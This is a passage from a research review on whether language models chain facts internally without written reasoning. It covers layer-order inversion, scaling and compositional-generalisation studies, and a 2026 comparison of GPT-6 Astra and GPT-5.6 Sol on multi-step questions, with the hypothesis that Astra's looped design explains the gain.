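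One proposed remedy, back attention, lets lower layers attend to the states that higher layers have computed at other positions. On arithmetic tasks, a one-layer transformer with back attention matched a two-layer transformer without it. Adding back attention also improved the accuracy of four pretrained models on five reasoning datasets. Like looping, it lets lower layers use a result that would otherwise be computed after they had finished.

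### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu and colleagues question whether pretrained models work through the steps in order. If each step has its own circuit, and the circuits lie in order of depth, the bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the final answer. To test this, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. If the model then writes about Texas, the copied state probably contained information about Texas. They applied the method at every layer, using two- to four-step questions that the model had answered correctly.

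On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They read the answer from the last token of the question, and the bridge entity from the last token of the name in the question. Where both could be read, the answer came first in 70% of four-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 37% of two-step questions. They report no inversion in two-step questions, which is true of the averages but not of every question.

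They propose that models recall and extract instead. Early layers bring up many facts that the words of the question make likely, in no fixed order, and attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. A model can recall the answer to a whole question without passing through the bridge entity, much as the Dallas shortcut leads straight to Austin. They express this as a mixture of routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) · (product of the success rates of the steps) + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other routes.

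The mixture predicts that direct recall supplies a larger share of the right answers when chains are longer or the model is weaker. Suppose the model chains the steps 70% of the time and recalls the answer directly 30% of the time, gets each step of a chain right with probability 0.7, and is right half the time when it recalls directly. Direct recall then supplies 30% of the right answers to two-step questions and 47% of those to four-step questions.

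A circuit that chains two facts can answer a question about them even if they never appeared together in training. In that case, direct recall works only if training linked the question to the answer in some other way. A model that relied on direct recall would improve with scale as it learned more associations, without getting better at composition.

The evidence for the inversion is weaker than the percentages suggest. Patchscopes gives noisy results for states from early layers, and the model may mention a common country or city by chance. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the gap in Llama 3 on four-step questions shrank to 0.1 (5.8 against 5.9). GPT-J showed no inversion on average, since the answer to four-step questions appeared at layer 9.5, after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4.

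An answer that can be read from a model's internal states may also have no effect on its output. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting early-layer states at the end of the question hurt GPT-J's answers more than corrupting the name's states did. In Llama 3, it had a much weaker effect than corrupting the name's states. Llama 3 therefore showed the least sign of depending on the early answer, even though it had the clearest inversion. Direct recall probably contributes to some answers, but these results don't rule out that Llama 3 answers mainly by chaining the two steps, with the early guess contributing little.

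### Experiments that could decide between the accounts

Swapping the bridge entity, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California, would test the recall account more directly than reading out states. Researchers could take questions where the final answer is readable before the bridge entity, and replace the bridge entity's state with a different entity's. If the answer changes to match, the model was chaining and the early answer was a guess or a by-product. If the answer stays the same, the model reached it another way. Researchers would also need to do the reverse, removing the early answer and leaving the bridge entity's state unchanged. Both tests should include facts that never appeared together in training, so that the model can't have memorised the combination.

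The most informative experiment for explaining failures would reverse the order of the invented and natural facts. Balesni and colleagues taught the model that an invented person likes Scala. Researchers could instead teach it an invented fact about Scala, then ask for that fact while identifying Scala only by its real creator. If the model lacks a usable copy of isolated facts in its later layers, it should fail, even though one of the two facts is natural. If one natural fact is enough, it should do about as well as in the original experiment.

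A missing copy of a fact and a bridge entity in the wrong form could still produce the same failure. To tell which is responsible, researchers could use the model whose later layers had learned where Hay was born. They would copy the state for "Hay" from a question that names Hay into the two-hop question about Russ's spouse, just before those layers begin. If the model then answers "Showing", it had the fact in the right place but couldn't look it up from the form of the bridge entity it had produced itself. If it still fails, and the same layers can answer the single question from that state, the fault lies in how the model connects the entity to the second relation.

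## Whether size, training data or repeated layers let models chain more steps

Scaling up a language model usually changes several things at once, and each could help the model chain facts for a different reason. The larger model has more parameters, which can store more facts or more copies of the same facts. It trains on more text, often of more varied kinds, and the variety gives it more practice at combining facts. It usually also has more layers, so it can carry out more steps of computation before it produces a token, which leaves room for a second lookup after the first. A looped transformer gains that room by repeating its layers, without extra parameters.

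### Two-hop questions in larger models

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size on each step separately. They tested Llama 2 models of three sizes on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

To test the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". The step counted as a success if this log-probability was higher than in a similar prompt about another song, such as "Thriller". To test the second step, they shifted the same internal state slightly in the direction that raised the log-probability fastest. This step counted as a success if the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly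 about Stevie Wonder's mother. Each test would succeed half the time by chance.

| Parameters | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 61% |

Only the first step improved with size. This fits the later results from small transformers, which usually failed because they couldn't use a fact as the second step. But the percentages measure how often a score moved in the right direction, however slightly, not how often the model answered correctly. They also come from whichever layer gave the best result.

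In a second study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested the answers of 41 models to 7,232 questions. To rule out shortcuts like the one from Dallas to Austin, they dropped any question whose starting entity and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded answers that a model could guess without seeing the starting entity, and scored each model only on questions where it knew both facts.

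GPT-4o got 7.6% of these two-fact questions right when it had to answer immediately, and 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Accuracy on immediate answers depended on the bridge entity, which links the two facts. When it was a country, GPT-4o got 84.5% right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, as in "who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born", they got 5.7% and 6.7%. GPT-4o's overall score for immediate answers is low because 96% of the questions use a year as the bridge entity.

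Size mattered much less. On questions where both models had learned the facts, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because training text often presents facts about a country together or combines them. The filter would not have prevented this, since it removed only questions whose starting entity and answer had a documented link. A model could still have learned to chain other facts through the same country.

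They also followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through training. Its training text is public, so they could confirm that no training sequence contained both the starting entity and the answer. For 110 questions, the model could recall both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of them it learned the single facts first. Even a fairly small model can therefore chain facts without a shortcut, but this one rarely did.

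### When the prompt supplies both facts

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested chaining without requiring models to recall facts. Each prompt gives the birth years of three people and matches each of three others to one of them born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Choosing one of the three years at random would be correct 33.3% of the time.

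The study compares transformers with linear models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. All the models were trained from scratch on the same filtered web text and had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens of training, every model was at least 99.1% accurate when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly. On the two-hop version, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, while all the other models stayed within 5 points of guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

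If a model guesses whenever it fails to chain, a score of 50% means it chained the statements about a quarter of the time (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.333 = 0.5). The failures can't come from a missing copy of a stored fact, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. If reading a "same year" statement is about as easy as reading a birth year, the failures also don't fit the product rule, under which two steps that each work 99% of the time would both work 98% of the time. The models seem to lack the connection between the steps.

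The result at 8 billion parameters suggests that size helps a little. But the largest models had 32 layers and the smallest 24, so the comparison mostly tests parameter count rather than depth. Capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became nearly perfect at a multi-hop retrieval task after training on examples of it. That network had extra connections between neighbouring tokens, but adding the same connections to the larger models did not make them reliable at two hops. The larger models probably got too little practice from ordinary web text, and Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining.

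These were base models with no later training to follow instructions, and the prompts contained no worked examples. The models were also trained on far less text than many others of their size. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. The test therefore shows that a trillion tokens of web text teaches little chaining, but it does not measure the limit for current commercial models.

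### Quantity and variety of data

More text doesn't necessarily contain more kinds of combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the amount of data from the variety of combinations. They trained a standard image-recognition network to name two properties of each picture, such as a digit and its colour, and controlled which combinations it saw.

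In one test, each property had three values and training covered six of the nine combinations. The network was almost perfect on those six, but its accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the other three. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3% to 17%.

Training on more combinations greatly improved accuracy on unseen ones. Accuracy was close to chance with under 10% of the possible combinations, between 60% and 80% with 25% to 75% of them, and above 90% on most datasets with more than 75%. But showing the network four times as many images of the same combinations still left accuracy drops of 60% to 80%.

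However, the test of data quantity was unusually harsh because it used only three combinations of digit and colour, so each digit appeared in one colour and each colour on one digit. If every 3 is red and nothing else is, a network can name both properties by looking only at the colour, and more pictures of red 3s won't correct this. Quantity might matter more once the training data separates the two properties.

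Uselis and colleagues also found a reason why variety helps. As the number of combinations grew, the network's representation of a picture came closer to a sum of two parts, one for each property. If the sum were exact, the network could represent an unseen combination using three familiar ones:

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle.

If representations are exact sums of sufficiently distinct parts, two combinations per value are provably enough to classify all the rest. Large pretrained vision models such as CLIP and DINOv2 have this structure only partly.

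### Two studies that disagree about scaling

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that ordinary networks do learn to handle new combinations as data and model size grow. Their main task has M modules, each a matrix of weights Θ_k. A task selects up to K modules, gives each a strength z_k, and transforms an input x into

Ω·ReLU(Σ z_k·Θ_k·x),

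where Ω is a final matrix that all tasks share. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce the same output.

Each task used up to three of 16 modules, which gives 560 possible sets of three before counting the different strengths. Networks did better on held-out combinations when they trained on more tasks and when they had more neurons or layers. The successful networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the task was described by a list of strengths, a sentence or a set of examples. Training had to include every module and combine every group of modules with modules outside it in at least some tasks.

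Redhardt and colleagues also prove that the number of neurons needed for a general solution grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows much faster. As in grokking, memorising would eventually be less efficient than learning the rule. The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with coloured objects on a grid. A network sees a grid and an ordered list of transformations, such as "move up, then rotate", and must produce the final grid. After training on single transformations and some pairs, the best of four networks got 81% of familiar tasks right but 0.1% of new pairs. The other three got none of the new pairs right. All four had about 1 million parameters. Larger versions did not generalise substantially better, and neither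 more examples nor longer training helped.

| | Redhardt and colleagues | Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts combine | Added together | Applied in order, each to the previous result |
| Networks | Simple multilayer networks | Four kinds of transformer |
| What they increased | Distinct tasks, neurons and layers | Parameters, examples and training time |
| Measure | Share of variation explained | Grids correct in every cell |
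| Result on new combinations | 95–100% | 0–0.1% on new pairs |

How the parts combine probably makes an important difference. A network can add modules together without working out an intermediate result, but it must work out where an object has moved before rotating it. Similarly, small transformers learned to compare two isolated facts but not to chain them.

Variety may also matter. Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks, while the extra examples in the grid study did not improve generalisation. The grid study's measure is also much stricter. If errors were independent across a grid of 100 cells, getting 81% of grids entirely right would require 99.8% accuracy per cell, and getting 0.1% right would require 93.3%. The measure could therefore hide some partial progress. But the networks also made a more basic mistake. They applied a transformation familiar from training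 when the instructions named another.

The best network in the grid study was a looped transformer, so extra passes through the same layers are not enough by themselves to chain steps. The looped transformers that learned to chain isolated facts had trained on about seven two-hop questions per practised fact. Researchers could test which difference between the studies explains their different results by increasing the number of distinct transformation pairs in the grid task, while keeping the number of examples fixed, at several model sizes.

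### GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning

A test from September 2026 suggests that frontier models have recently become much better at chaining steps. Rohan Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 handwritten prompts. Subramani instructed the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens on any of the 540 samples from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

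In one group of questions, the model had to identify the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then lengthened the chain by describing the city less directly.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
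| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Under the product rule, each added step should multiply accuracy by that step's own success rate. Astra's results would then imply success rates of 70% for finding the capital, 89% for finding the river and 32% for finding Einstein's birthplace. The first two rates are plausible, and the fall in accuracy from 70% to 62% when the river step is added is small enough to be chance. The 32% rate is implausible because Einstein's birthplace is very well known. If Astra recalls it nearly every time, the rule predicts about 62% accuracy on the longest question, or 12 correct answers in 20. Astra got only four right, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

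One possible explanation is that Astra was running out of layers. Each new step comes at the start of the chain, so all the lookups after it have to happen later in the computation. Accuracy could then hold up for a few steps and fall sharply once there are no layers left for the last lookup. Sol's scores are too close to zero to test either explanation.

These results also come from sampling single questions repeatedly. The model does nearly the same computation each time and then picks a word at random according to its probabilities, so 62% is roughly the probability it assigns to the right answer, not the rate at which separate steps succeed. A proper test of the rule would use many different questions of each length and ask about every step separately.

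The comparison between the models is more convincing. On another question, which describes a physicist through the grain used to brew sake, Astra scored 100% and Sol 0%. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Subramani made up many of the questions, and so thinks it unlikely that Astra had seen the answers in training, though the model may not have carried out every step. Both models failed every time on a cipher that they had to work out from one example.

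### Whether looping explains the gain

Astra appears to be a looped transformer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several other OpenAI researchers responded to press coverage of the design by saying the company had limited Astra's use of it. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also describes the likely design as a looped transformer.

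Subramani suggests that looping explains the improvement. A looped model gets more than one chance to retrieve facts stored in its early layers, and the whole internal state it can pass back to those layers holds more information than one written word. This remains a hypothesis because the test doesn't isolate looping. By Subramani's account, OpenAI instead attributes the gain to Astra being more intelligent, which Subramani finds too vague because it doesn't identify a mechanism.

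The small looped transformers make the hypothesis plausible, but Astra and Sol differ in other ways too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions changes to the mix of pretraining data and to the grading of answers in later training. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, points out that a larger model could also do more of its work internally and write fewer reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. That finding fits all of these explanations, because better pretraining can mean a larger model, better data or a different architecture.

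To separate size from looping, researchers could train four models on the same text, with P standing for the baseline's number of parameters:

| Model | Different layers | Passes | Parameters | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 1 | P | 16 |
| Looped | 16 | 2 | P | 32 |
| Deeper | 32 | 1 | 2P | 32 |
| Wider | 16 | 1 | 2P | 16 |

They would then compare the models on chains of different lengths, using only facts that all four can recall. If sequential computation matters, the looped and deeper models should both beat the baseline, and the wider one should not. If parameters matter, the deeper and wider models should improve and the looped one should stay close to the baseline. If looping helps by making every stored fact available again on the second pass, the looped model should beat even the deeper one, especially when the second fact never appeared as part of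 a chain in training. Repeating the experiment with more two-hop examples in the training text would show how far such training can substitute for more sequential computation or more parameters.

If Astra's design allows a variable number of passes, OpenAI could run a more direct test by asking the same questions and changing only the number of passes. Accuracy might drop with fewer passes just because the model rarely used that number in training. Researchers could check for this by including single-fact questions. If accuracy held on those but fell on longer chains, the model would be using the extra passes to chain facts.
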